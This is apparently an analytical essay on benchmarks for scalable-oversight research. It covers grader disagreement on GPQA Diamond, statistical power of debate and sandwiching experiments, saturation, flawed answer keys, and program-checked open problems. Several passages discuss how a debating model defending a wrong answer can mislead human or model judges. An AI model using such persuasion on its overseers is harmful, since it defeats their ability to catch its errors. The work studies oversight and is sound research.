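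Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed on only 8% of GPT-5's answers. GPT-5's overall score was nearly the same under both graders, so Omni-Judge's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances must have roughly cancelled out. They didn't cancel for every model. For example, Gemini 3 Pro moved to first place when GPT-5 mini was the grader. On the hardest quarter of the problems, one model's scores from the two graders differed by 12 points.

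Most of the errors came from treating equal expressions as different. Sometimes the expressions differed only in whether a fraction was simplified. In a harder case, the answer key gave the sum of min(*n* + 1 − *i*, 2*i* − 1) for *i* from 1 to *n*, and GPT-5 had answered *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. For *n* = 3, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the formula gives 12/3 = 4. Proving that the two are equal for every *n* takes some mathematics, so a grader may need subject knowledge even with the answer key.

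A better grader also sticks more closely to a wrong answer key. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key listed four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it didn't match the key. Omni-Judge accepted it, but for bad reasons.

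### Why oversight experiments keep the options

A debate needs two positions, so if the question has no options, someone has to supply a wrong answer for the second debater to defend. A choice between two answers also makes the results easy to interpret, because a judge who learned nothing would score 50%.

The experimenter still has to choose the wrong answer, and this choice can matter as much as the question. In the flower problem, a debater who defends 0 has to argue that white parents always have white offspring. One counterexample refutes this: a plant with two working copies of A and none of B, crossed with a plant with two working copies of B and none of A, has only purple offspring. A debater who defends 18/49 can present three correct steps before the faulty one.

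Michael and colleagues chose the option that QuALITY's annotators had most often named as the best wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues picked one of the wrong options at random, including for GPQA. Suppose a judge can dismiss one of a question's three wrong options at sight but can't tell the other two from the right answer. With a random wrong option, the judge's unaided score is

(1/3 × 100) + (2/3 × 50) = 67%,

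compared with 50% if the experimenter always uses one of the two plausible options. If a debate raises accuracy on the plausible options from 50% to 80%, the measured gain is 30 points in the second design and only 20 in the first. Two experiments with the same questions, judges and debaters could therefore report different benefits.

An option that breaks a basic condition of the problem, as in the Kraus-operator question, makes a poor rival because the honest debater can refute it with one check. If the rival is also correct, like "does not change" in MMLU-Pro, a judge can be penalized for accepting a sound argument. GPQA's records could help by showing which wrong option most non-experts chose. That option has already misled people like the judges, and an expert can confirm that it is wrong.

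### Choosing between answers or judging one

Outside an experiment, an overseer usually gets one answer, with no guarantee that it is right, and has to decide whether to trust it. Choosing between two answers is easier when one is guaranteed to be right, because a judge who can rule out one knows the other is correct. *Confirmation bias* told participants that only one choice could be correct, so at least one of the two arguments had a flaw. It also warned them that both arguments might be flawed, so a bad argument for one answer did not prove the other.

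A judge can score well when choosing between two answers and still accept many wrong answers when shown one at a time. Suppose a judge recognizes a wrong answer 60% of the time and otherwise has no idea. When choosing between two answers, the judge guesses on the remaining 40% of questions, gets half of those right, and scores 80%. If the same judge sees one answer at a time and accepts any they can't fault, they accept 40% of the wrong answers.

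*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used the single-answer format for programming and logic puzzles. One model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a judge model accepts or rejects it. Nobody has to write a wrong option, and no model has to defend an answer it wouldn't have given. Elasky and colleagues argue that forcing a consultant to defend such an answer can make consultancy look worse than it is.

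Plain accuracy is misleading in this format because it depends on how often the proposer is right. The table compares two hypothetical judges who see 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

| | Accepts everything | Checks each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1. For each verdict, "right" or "wrong", an F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct with the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores. A judge who accepts every answer gets a low macro-F1. But macro-F1 also changes with the proportion of right answers, so experiments should also report how often judges accept wrong answers and how often they reject right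 ones. Accepting a wrong answer is usually worse in training, because it rewards the model for the mistake, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

The single-answer format also needs wrong answers for the judge to assess, and a model that scores 96% on Diamond produces only about eight. To compare the formats fairly, researchers could show one group of judges the right answer next to a plausible wrong one, a second group the same wrong answer alone, and a third group the right answer alone.

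Builders can prepare a set for all of these uses by writing questions that make sense without options. Non-experts would first write their own answers and then choose among the options. The first stage would measure what they can find without seeing the options, and builders could use their most common mistakes as wrong answers in later debates.

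## How much can a few hundred questions show?

GPQA's Diamond set has 198 questions. If the same specialists had written another 198, any given model would have found them slightly easier or harder. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one such set to the next. For a share *p* of right answers to *n* independent questions, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

On Diamond, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points for a model that scores 50% and 1.5 points for one that scores 95%. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true level from 43% to 57%.

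Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged AI developers to publish standard errors with their scores. Miller treats the questions in a set as a sample from a much larger, hypothetical population. The chance involved in selecting questions matters for Diamond because few people need a model to answer its 198 questions in particular. Someone who cared only about those questions could ignore this source of error.

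By this measure, the leading models on Diamond are tied. The top three on Vals AI's leaderboard in September 2026 scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The first and third are 0.75 points apart, which is half a standard error, or about one and a half questions.

Two models' scores can be compared more precisely when both answer the same questions, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If the first model alone is right on *b* of the *n* questions and the second alone on *c*, their scores differ by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c*)/*n*. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 2 on Diamond, the difference is 1.0 percentage points and its standard error is 1.2 points. Treating two scores near 95% as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points.

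### What more runs can fix

A model's answers vary from run to run, so testers often average several runs. With *K* runs, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + variance within a question/*K*)/*n*.

The first term reflects how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, and the second how much its answers to the same question vary. More runs reduce only the second. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes the first variance 1/12 and the second 1/6. With 198 questions, the standard error falls from 3.6 percentage points with one run to 2.2 with ten, and stays above 2 however many runs the tester adds.

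Miller also calculates the smallest difference between two models' scores that a 198-question test would detect 80% of the time. It falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. The example seems to contain a slip. Miller uses 1/9 for the between-question variance of the difference, but the example's assumptions give 1/12, which changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared published Diamond scores for eight models with its own results. The published scores came from the developers, except for one from a third party that the developer had endorsed. Six of the eight were higher than Epoch's, by up to 2.8 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

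This rules out large exaggerations but not small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so the test could flag only gaps larger than about 4 to 6 points. Those standard errors also seem too large for comparing Epoch's scores with the developers'. Epoch runs most models 16 times on Diamond, so random variation in the answers would give GPT-5 a standard error of at most about 0.6 points, but Epoch lists 2.2. The rest presumably comes from the choice of questions, which was the same for Epoch and the developers.

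More runs also can't remove a difference caused by test settings. Anthropic reported 65% on Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to settings, and more runs would only have made its figure more precise. Epoch's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows that popular testing programs word the Diamond prompt differently and use different defaults for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Even so, Epoch found that developers' scores on Diamond generally match independent runs.

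Taking a majority vote over many runs can raise the expected score, unlike averaging the runs' scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 50.6% on Diamond with single answers and 56.1% with the most common of 64 answers.

### Error bars for small sets

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation is too inaccurate for sets with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

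The approximation is worst near 0 and 100%. If a model answers all 19 of Diamond's biology questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if no doubt remained. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 189 right answers out of 198, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 91.6% to 97.6%, compared with 92.6% to 98.4% for the usual interval, so the choice of formula moves the limits by about a point on the whole set. The choice matters much more for a single subject. For 19 right answers out of 19, the Wilson interval runs from 83% to 100%, while the usual interval has zero width, with both limits at 100%.

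These simple intervals also assume that the questions are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested what happens when they aren't, using school mathematics problems that come in many variants of the same template. If each source supplies *m* questions, and results from the same source have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

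1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

In Qiu's data, the correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74. A hundred problems from ten templates therefore have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, and they provide about as much information as 13 independent problems. Across repeated draws, scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points with ten templates and 2.7 with a hundred. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template sets contained the true score 51% of the time.

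Experiments with QuALITY can understate the standard error, since several of its questions are about the same story. On DROP, another reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. GPQA's questions don't share passages. Questions by the same writer may still resemble each other, though presumably much less than variants of one template.

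### How many judgments an oversight experiment needs

Suppose that one group of judges chooses between two answers with only a web browser, and another group also sees a debate. The power of the experiment is its chance of detecting a real effect. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent judgments needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

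where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' true accuracies. The table assumes 20 minutes per judgment, the time Rein allowed for a non-expert's attempt at a GPQA question, and $100 an hour.

| Rise in accuracy | Judgments per group | Total time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 36 | 24 hours | $2,400 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 257 hours | $25,700 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 1,040 hours | $104,000 |

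Halving the effect roughly quadruples the cost. Detecting a five-point gain would cost nearly as much as building GPQA did.

Giving both groups the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. Each question needs different judges in the two groups, because someone who has read the debate can't then judge the question as if they hadn't. If the two groups' results on the same question have correlation *r*, detecting a ten-point gain takes about 385 × (1 − *r*) questions, with one judgment per question in each group. If judges' chances of success were spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%, and both groups found the same questions hard, *r* would be about a third and about 257 questions would be enough.

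However, pairing helps least on the questions best suited to oversight research. If unaided judges can only guess, their results are random and don't correlate with the other group's, so *r* is zero and the experiment still needs 385 questions. Using the same questions for both groups is worthwhile even so, because it takes no extra effort and ensures that neither group gets an easier set.

An experimenter can also have each judge work in both conditions, with different questions in each, as Bowman and colleagues did. This keeps differences in the judges' general ability from distorting the comparison.

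### Many judgments on few questions

With 198 questions, 385 judgments per group means about two judges per question. Judgments on the same question are not independent, because if the debater on the wrong side finds a very persuasive argument, it may fool everyone who reads that debate. Adding judges to that debate shows more precisely how persuasive it is, but reveals little about how debates on other questions would go.

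Suppose that unaided judges guess on every question, and that the benefit of a debate varies between questions with variance *v*. With *n* questions and *K* judges per question in each group, the variance of the measured gain is

(*v* + (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − *v*)/*K*)/*n*.

The next table shows how many judges per question each group would need on Diamond for 80% power.

| Standard deviation of the benefit | To detect a rise to 60% | To detect a rise to 55% |
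|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2 | 8 |
| 20 points | 3 | 20 |
| 30 points | 3 | No number is enough |

A standard deviation of 30 points is large but possible. It would occur if debates raised judges' accuracy to 90% on half of the questions and lowered it to 30% on the other half by misleading them, for an average of 60%. Detecting a five-point gain requires a standard error of 1.8 points or less, but with this much variation, 198 questions leave a standard error of 2.1 points even with unlimited judges. The experimenter would need about 920 questions, with two judges per question in each group.

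Having too few judges causes the same problem. Bowman and colleagues had five contractors per task, each answering 100 questions in each condition. If results from the same person have a correlation of only 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, and 500 judgments give about as much information as 168 independent ones. Having the same people work in both conditions cancels out differences in their general ability, but not differences in how much each person gains from the model's help.

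Five judges are also too few to show how much judges vary. Qiu ran into this problem with SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with tasks from 12 software projects. When a sample of 40 tasks came from only two projects, intervals calculated by resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that used a correlation estimated from earlier systems' results contained it about 94% of the time. Oversight researchers could use estimates from earlier experiments in the same way if the researchers who ran them had published every judgment.

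### How selection distorts human scores

Filtering a question set to make it search-resistant also distorts the human scores reported with it. If three people guess on each of 64 four-option questions, on average all three miss 27 of them, exactly one is right on another 27, and two or three are right on the remaining ten. GPQA's rule for its Diamond subset drops those ten. On the other 54, the guessers have 27 right answers in 162 attempts, so they appear to score 17%, though their true rate is 25%.

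More generally, if non-experts have the same chance *p* of answering each question correctly, their recorded score after this filter is

*p*/(1 + 2*p*).

Rein and colleagues recorded a non-expert score of about 22% on Diamond, which is below chance. Non-experts with a 34% chance of answering each question correctly, their average on the extended set, would appear to score 20% after the filter, so the recorded score is no evidence that the questions actively mislead people or that Diamond resists search better than the extended set does. By the formula, 22% corresponds to a true rate of 39%, though this is only a rough guide because real questions vary in difficulty.

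The way questions were selected for Diamond raised the expert validators' accuracy, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives as 81.2%. It is below 100% because a question could be included even if one of its two experts got it wrong, as long as the mistake was clear.

Under that rule, experts with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly would appear to score 77% if all their mistakes were clear enough to qualify, 85% if half were, and 100% if none were. A recorded 81.2% could therefore come from experts whose true rate is about 70%.

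In 2024, OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs to take Diamond for comparison with its o1 model. *s1* (2025), a paper about training a reasoning model, gives their score as 69.7%, which would correspond to 138 right answers out of 198. If each question had one attempt, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 76%, which excludes 81.2%.

Selection alone could explain the difference, but the new experts may also have had less time or less suitable specialties. OpenAI's announcement mentions the experts' PhDs but not how many experts there were or how much time they had. McCaslin and colleagues ask for both in their reporting standard.

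The fresh score is still the better estimate of how a specialist would do on Diamond, because nobody chose the questions according to those specialists' answers. The choice of baseline also affects when models overtook the experts. OpenAI's o1 beat the new experts in September 2024, but the first model to beat Stanford HAI's baseline was o3, late that year.

Builders can avoid the distortion by having one group of people filter the questions and another measure how hard the remaining ones are, as LiveBrowseComp did. Testing the second group on a random sample keeps the extra cost modest. For example, 200 attempts at 20 minutes each would cost about $6,700 and give a standard error of at most 3.5 points, provided each attempt is on a different question.

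### More questions or more checks?

The next table quantifies the trade-off Rein describes between checking questions and collecting more of them. It shows what $120,000 would buy, using his time estimates and three non-expert attempts per question. As in the earlier examples, 20% of drafts are flawed, and each expert answers 80% of the sound ones correctly. Each expert also matches a flawed key 25% of the time, independently of the others. A question stays in the set only if every expert matches its key. For simplicity, the non-experts' results don't affect which questions stay.

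| Expert checks per question | Questions written | Questions kept | Flawed share | Standard error at 50% | A true 10-point gain appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 686 | 473 | 7.2% | 2.3 points | 8.6 points |
| 2 | 600 | 315 | 2.4% | 2.8 points | 9.5 points |
| 4 | 480 | 158 | 0.2% | 4.0 points | Almost 10 points |

The last column assumes that judges are marked correct on a flawed item when they choose the wrong answer. The second check removes most of the bias but slightly increases the standard error. Going from two checks to four removes little more bias and halves the question set. If the flaws come from common misconceptions, so that experts match flawed keys half the time, the second check lowers the flawed share only from 13.5% to 8.9%.

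For a single experiment, one check may be enough, since the larger set more than makes up for the weaker effect. Over several experiments, a second check can save money because judges spend less paid time on flawed items. Detecting a true ten-point gain takes about 527 judgments per group with 7.2% of items flawed and 425 with 2.4%, a difference of about $6,800 per experiment. The second check adds about $40,000 to the cost of building a set of 315 questions, so it pays for itself after about six experiments.

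Checking the questions matters even more when the set is used to compare strong models. If 7.2% of the items are flawed, the accuracy ceiling is about 93%, which is lower than the leading models' scores on Diamond. Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme example of a large set with too little checking. With 2,500 questions, its standard error is at most one percentage point, but experts dispute at least 15% of its answer keys, and adding more questions of the same quality would not reduce that share.

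The order of the checks also affects how many hours they take. In the two-check example, if non-experts tried only the 315 questions that had passed both expert checks, the builders would save 285 of the 1,200 hours. They could use that time for more questions or a new human baseline.

If the builders only want the average non-expert score, they should spread the attempts over as many questions as possible. When question difficulty is evenly distributed, as in Miller's example, one attempt at each of 600 questions gives a standard error of 2.0 points, while three attempts at each of 200 give 2.6. Repeated attempts are useful mainly for deciding which questions to keep.

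## What is a set worth once models outscore its expert validators?

GPQA was meant for models with less scientific knowledge than specialists, but the leading models fit that description for only about a year after its release. The table shows scores on the Diamond set. The first score comes from the GPQA paper, the last from Artificial Analysis, and the rest from Vals AI.

| Date | Model | Score on Diamond |
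|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 38.8% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| Late 2024 | o1 | 73.2% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 85.6% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

Scores rose by fewer than five points, or about nine questions, in the last ten months. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from May, calls GPQA "clearly saturated". Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, dates the saturation to winter 2025 and considers two years a long time for a test to last. Some supposedly hard mathematics sets were saturated as soon as o1 came out. Burnham presents GPQA as a case where expensive validation was worth the money.

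### What counts as saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-only tests for language models. They call a test saturated when its leading models are close to the best score anyone has observed and the differences between them are too small to be statistically reliable. Human scores play no part in the definition. To measure saturation, they compare the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅, on a test with *n* questions:

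*D* = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/√*n*)

saturation index = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅)/*D*)²).

An index near 1 means the top five are practically tied, and the study counts 0.7 or more as high. The study's top five scores on Diamond ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index of 0.88. The top five on Vals AI's final leaderboard ranged from 93.9% to 95.5%, which gives 0.97.

Akhtar and colleagues divided by √*n*, where the usual standard error divides by *n*, so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. This treats Diamond's 198 questions as if there were only 14. With *n* in the formula, the two figures fall to 0.16 and 0.64, neither of which counts as high. When the researchers tried this, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same band, out of five, though the order of the tests changed little. The index is therefore better for comparing tests than for judging whether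 any one of them is finished.

By the study's index, 29 of the 60 tests had high saturation. Age and size were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller tests more saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because a larger *n* lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. Age had a modest effect, with 43% of tests from the past two years saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old.

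Neither keeping the test questions private nor asking for free responses instead of multiple choice made a clear difference, though only eight of the tests were private. Expert-written tests held up better than others of similar age, which is consistent with Burnham's view of GPQA. However, the groups differed too much in age to support a firm conclusion.

A saturated test is a poor way to choose between the leading models. Oversight researchers, however, want to know whether people still fail it without help, which the index does not measure.

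### When the model knows more than the expert

Sandwiching needs experts who know more than the model. On Diamond, GPT-6 Astra scores 96%, compared with about 81% for the original expert validators and 70% for the experts OpenAI recruited later. (Artificial Analysis gives the experts' score as 65%, but that figure belongs to the larger, unfiltered set.)

If an expert is right 81% of the time, the model 96%, and their errors are independent, then one of them alone is right on

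(0.96 × 0.19) + (0.81 × 0.04) = 21.5%

of the questions. In 85% of those cases it is the model. An expert brought in at the end to mark the non-experts' answers would therefore often mark a right answer wrong. The experimenter could side with the model instead, but then nobody would be checking the model.

Experiments with a fixed answer key, such as Bowman and colleagues', are in a better position. A key can be more reliable than any one validator because the writer had longer to work on the question and other specialists checked it. But once models outscore the validators, a disagreement between model and key is weaker evidence that the model is wrong.

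Suppose 4% of a set's items are flawed. A model from 2023 that picks the keyed answer on 40% of the sound items and 25% of the flawed ones scores 39%, and only 5% of its disagreements with the key involve a flawed item. A model that picks the keyed answer on 98% of the sound items and half of the flawed ones scores 96%. About half of its disagreements involve a flawed item, so each one is worth having an expert check.

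The few answers from a leading model that are still marked wrong on Diamond are therefore a poor test of whether judges can catch its natural errors, because perhaps half of them are not errors.

### Beyond the accuracy ceiling

The accuracy ceiling depends on how many questions are flawed. Above it, a higher score may mean only that a model has become better at predicting question writers' mistakes. According to LabIndex, a website that catalogues AI tests, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of Diamond's questions may be invalid and at least 90% are valid. The 8% figure is more than twice the 3.5% that Recchia and colleagues marked as unreliable, or the 3.6% that Land and Bikel flagged with a statistical method.

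If the 8% estimate is right, about 16 questions are invalid and the ceiling is 92%. GPT-6 Astra misses seven questions, so it must choose the keyed answer on at least nine of those 16. Random guessing would match the key on about four. The model may have predicted the writers' intended answers or been trained on the answer key, or some of the 16 questions may be valid.

With seven unreliable questions, the ceiling is 96.5%, and the model has nearly reached it. A later model's score of 98% would not necessarily reflect more scientific knowledge.

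A simple check would be to report scores on the disputed questions separately. If a new model answers three more questions correctly and all three are among the seven that Recchia and colleagues marked, it has probably learned the writers' mistakes or seen the answer key. If the gains are all on undisputed questions, it has probably become better at the science. But seven questions are too few to show anything except a large shift.

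### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer set on which a model has scored close to the maximum. Specialists contributed 50 theoretical physics problems whose answers, as far as the researchers knew, were not publicly available. A leading expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in a day or less without AI, but experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. The researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. They did not reject problems that models could solve.

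Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One problem, for example, is based on a published study of black holes in five-dimensional spacetime but requires a result in four dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, change the equations and solve them numerically. One of the paper's authors needed about a day.

GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run code, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3. It solved 46 without web search. Each figure comes from a single run, and with 50 problems the 95% Wilson interval for the higher score extends from about 90% to nearly 100%.

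The one problem the model missed, which no other model solved either, gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. Chandra and colleagues note that anyone who starts from the equation has information the solver lacks, and that the intended solution relies on a loose reading of the question.

At first, GPT-6 Astra appeared to have failed several other problems. The researchers went back to the contributors, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case. An automated analysis also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and the researchers accepted every convention that models had used.

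The answers are mostly long decimals or lists of whole numbers, so agreement between a model and an expert is much stronger evidence that an answer is right than it would be on a multiple-choice test. Two solvers who pick wrong options at random on a four-option question will agree a third of the time, but two who make different mistakes in a long calculation will almost never reach the same decimals. They could still agree on a wrong answer if both copied the same faulty formula from the literature. Some contributors also solved their problems with AI tools, so the expert's answer was not always independent of model output.

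The result covers well-defined calculations. Chandra and colleagues still think physicists have to choose which questions are worth asking, and they find that current agents are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first is too hard.

### Can models repair the answer key?

If a model can find errors that specialists missed, it makes sense to have one check the answer keys of older sets. Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath, its set of original mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* had already reported faults in two of the hardest problems, which had denied several versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 credit for right answers.

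Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. People then reviewed the whole set. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. This is higher than the first estimate, perhaps because it includes errors that were not fatal.

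Models can also help without solving the problems. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for questions on which many models' results fit poorly with their results on other questions. The method flagged 50 questions for an expert to review. In two sets that other researchers had already cleaned, the expert found 16 more invalid questions. Some were school mathematics problems whose answer keys treated exponential processes, such as depreciation by a percentage, as linear.

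But such methods can miss most of the errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several signals based on the probabilities that models give to each option. Experts had marked nine of 373 MMLU questions as flawed, and the signals found between two and four of them.

In each of these cases, a person could check the flag. Flags are harder to verify when the model's opinion is the main evidence. In the medical audit from *From Small to Large*, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 68 of the 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed and kept 60 of the flags. It judged only four keys to be plainly wrong and two to be out of date, called 39 questions ambiguous, and thought another 15 had an equally good alternative answer. Dropping all the questions it flagged across the whole audit raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost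 unchanged. That doesn't confirm the flags, because models with the same misconceptions as the auditor would gain too.

Zhai and colleagues had experts approve each change when they repaired Humanity's Last Exam, which is the obvious safeguard. But an expert who changes the answer key after reading a model's argument is doing the same job as the judge in an oversight experiment. The experiment is meant to test whether people can tell when a capable model is wrong, and relying on the repaired key assumes that experts can.

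Researchers can measure how well experts judge proposed corrections. Suppose a model proposes 100 corrections, 70 of them right, and experts accept 95% of the right ones. If they also accept 20% of the wrong ones, about 8% of the accepted corrections will be wrong. If they accept half of the wrong ones, about 18% will be. To estimate how often experts accept wrong corrections, researchers could mix in some they know to be false, each with a persuasive argument from a model.

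Other repairs don't depend on how persuasive the model is. Reviewers can check a counterexample to a mathematical claim line by line, or recompute a numerical answer with separately written code. *Beyond Accuracy* settled doubtful keys by going back to the original exam materials. If none of these is possible, an expert can solve the question before seeing the model's answer. For an oversight experiment, dropping a disputed question is usually safer than adopting the model's answer as the new key.

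### What oversight experiments can still use

A set like Diamond can still test whether a debate helps or misleads a human judge who has no other AI to consult, because people have not improved at organic chemistry just because models have. A stronger model makes the test harder, because it can choose the most convincing case against the right answer.

For sandwiching, the experimenter can use an older model. GPT-4o scored 50% on Diamond and GPT-4.1 scored 65%, both above the non-experts and below the experts. Llama 3.3 70B also scored 50%, and its weights are public, so no company can withdraw it halfway through a series of experiments. But an older model may also argue less skilfully, so people who can supervise GPT-4o may not be able to supervise its successors.

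Newer problems offer an alternative. On TheoPhysEval, with web access, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Some of the models' mistakes would be obvious to an expert. On the black-hole problem, for instance, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both used the published formulas for five dimensions without changing them for four. A judge would have to notice that a formula from a real paper did not apply. Before relying on these problems, someone would have to measure how well physicists from other fields do on them without AI.

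Many experiments use a weak model as the judge instead of a person, and this is where progress has done more damage. If a judge model scores *s* on four-option questions because it knows some answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy when choosing between two answers, with no debate, is

1/3 + 2*s*/3.

The next table applies this to Vals AI's scores on Diamond.

| Judge model | Score with four options | Expected accuracy with two | Most a debate could add |
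|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 54% | 46 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.2% | 63% | 37 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 63.4% | 76% | 24 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.5% | 85% | 15 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 88.9% | 93% | 7 points |

GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen 3.8 27B are small by current standards, but they already answer most of the questions correctly, so even a perfect debate could hardly improve their results. A researcher who picked one of them as a judge because it is much weaker than the debaters could wrongly conclude that debate doesn't work.

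Keeping only the questions that the judge gets wrong is a poor remedy, because it raises the share of flawed questions. Qwen misses about 22 of Diamond's questions. If those include the seven that Recchia and colleagues marked, the seven would make up nearly a third of the new set.

Turning off a model's reasoning can weaken it. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 84.3% with reasoning and 65.2% without. But a judge weakened this way lacks time to think as well as knowledge, which resembles the time limits in the QuALITY experiments. Its failures may therefore be poor evidence about a judge that has unlimited time to think and still can't follow the science.

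A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either. Laguna M.1 scored 27%, close to chance, while Laguna XS.2 scored 55%. M.1 wrote much longer responses, and some of them may have been cut off or failed to state the answer in the required form. Researchers should test each judge with the same answer pairs and settings it will have in the debate, and read some of its responses.

### Problems whose answers nobody knows

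The Epoch AI newsletter suggests that builders of new tests give up at least one of four familiar features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and experts who do better than AI. Most of these changes don't solve the problem for oversight research. In one of the newsletter's examples, models match photographed furniture parts to the instruction steps that use them. The best models scored about 40%, but ordinary people can do this in under half an hour, so a judge would need no help.

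Dropping the requirement that experts outperform models is more relevant here. FrontierMath: Open Problems, also from Epoch AI, consists of mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve. There is no answer key. Each contributor writes a program that checks whether a proposed solution works, and Burnham reviews every problem. Contributors can work in parallel, so the main bottleneck is thinking of problems that are unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program.

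A small puzzle, long since solved, shows how this can work. Five points are joined in pairs by ten lines, and the task is to colour each line red or blue so that no three points form a triangle of a single colour. Anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at all ten triangles. With 100 points and a more complicated rule, every mathematician might fail to find a solution, but a program can still check all 161,700 triangles in moments.

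Models have begun to solve these problems. According to AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve one, about hypergraphs, in which a single "line" can join more than two points. Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution. Three other model versions later solved it.

The checking program replaces the expert at the top of the sandwich, however far the model's ability exceeds anyone's. The program can still contain a bug or test a slightly different condition from the one in the question. Such a mistake would be hard to notice because no one has a correct answer to compare with the output, which is why Brian's review was useful.

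Programs of this kind also check only one side of a dispute. If a model says that no valid colouring exists for six points, a computer can confirm this by testing all 32,768 colourings. With 50 points there are 2¹²²⁵ colourings, far too many to try, so the claim needs a proof. A formal proof, written so that a computer can verify each step, can settle it. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem among those that AI agents have solved, and OpenAI released a formal proof with that solution.

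In an oversight experiment, the experimenter would have to hide the checking program from the judge, because a judge who could run it would not need the debate. A judge who can program might still write one from the question alone. The experiment needs right answers as well as wrong ones, so a problem becomes useful only after some model has solved it, and the solution may then appear online. Judges could compare that solution with other models' failed attempts, and the program would determine which answer was correct. This gives a dependable answer key without an expert who knows more than the model, but only for questions whose answers are much easier to check than to find.

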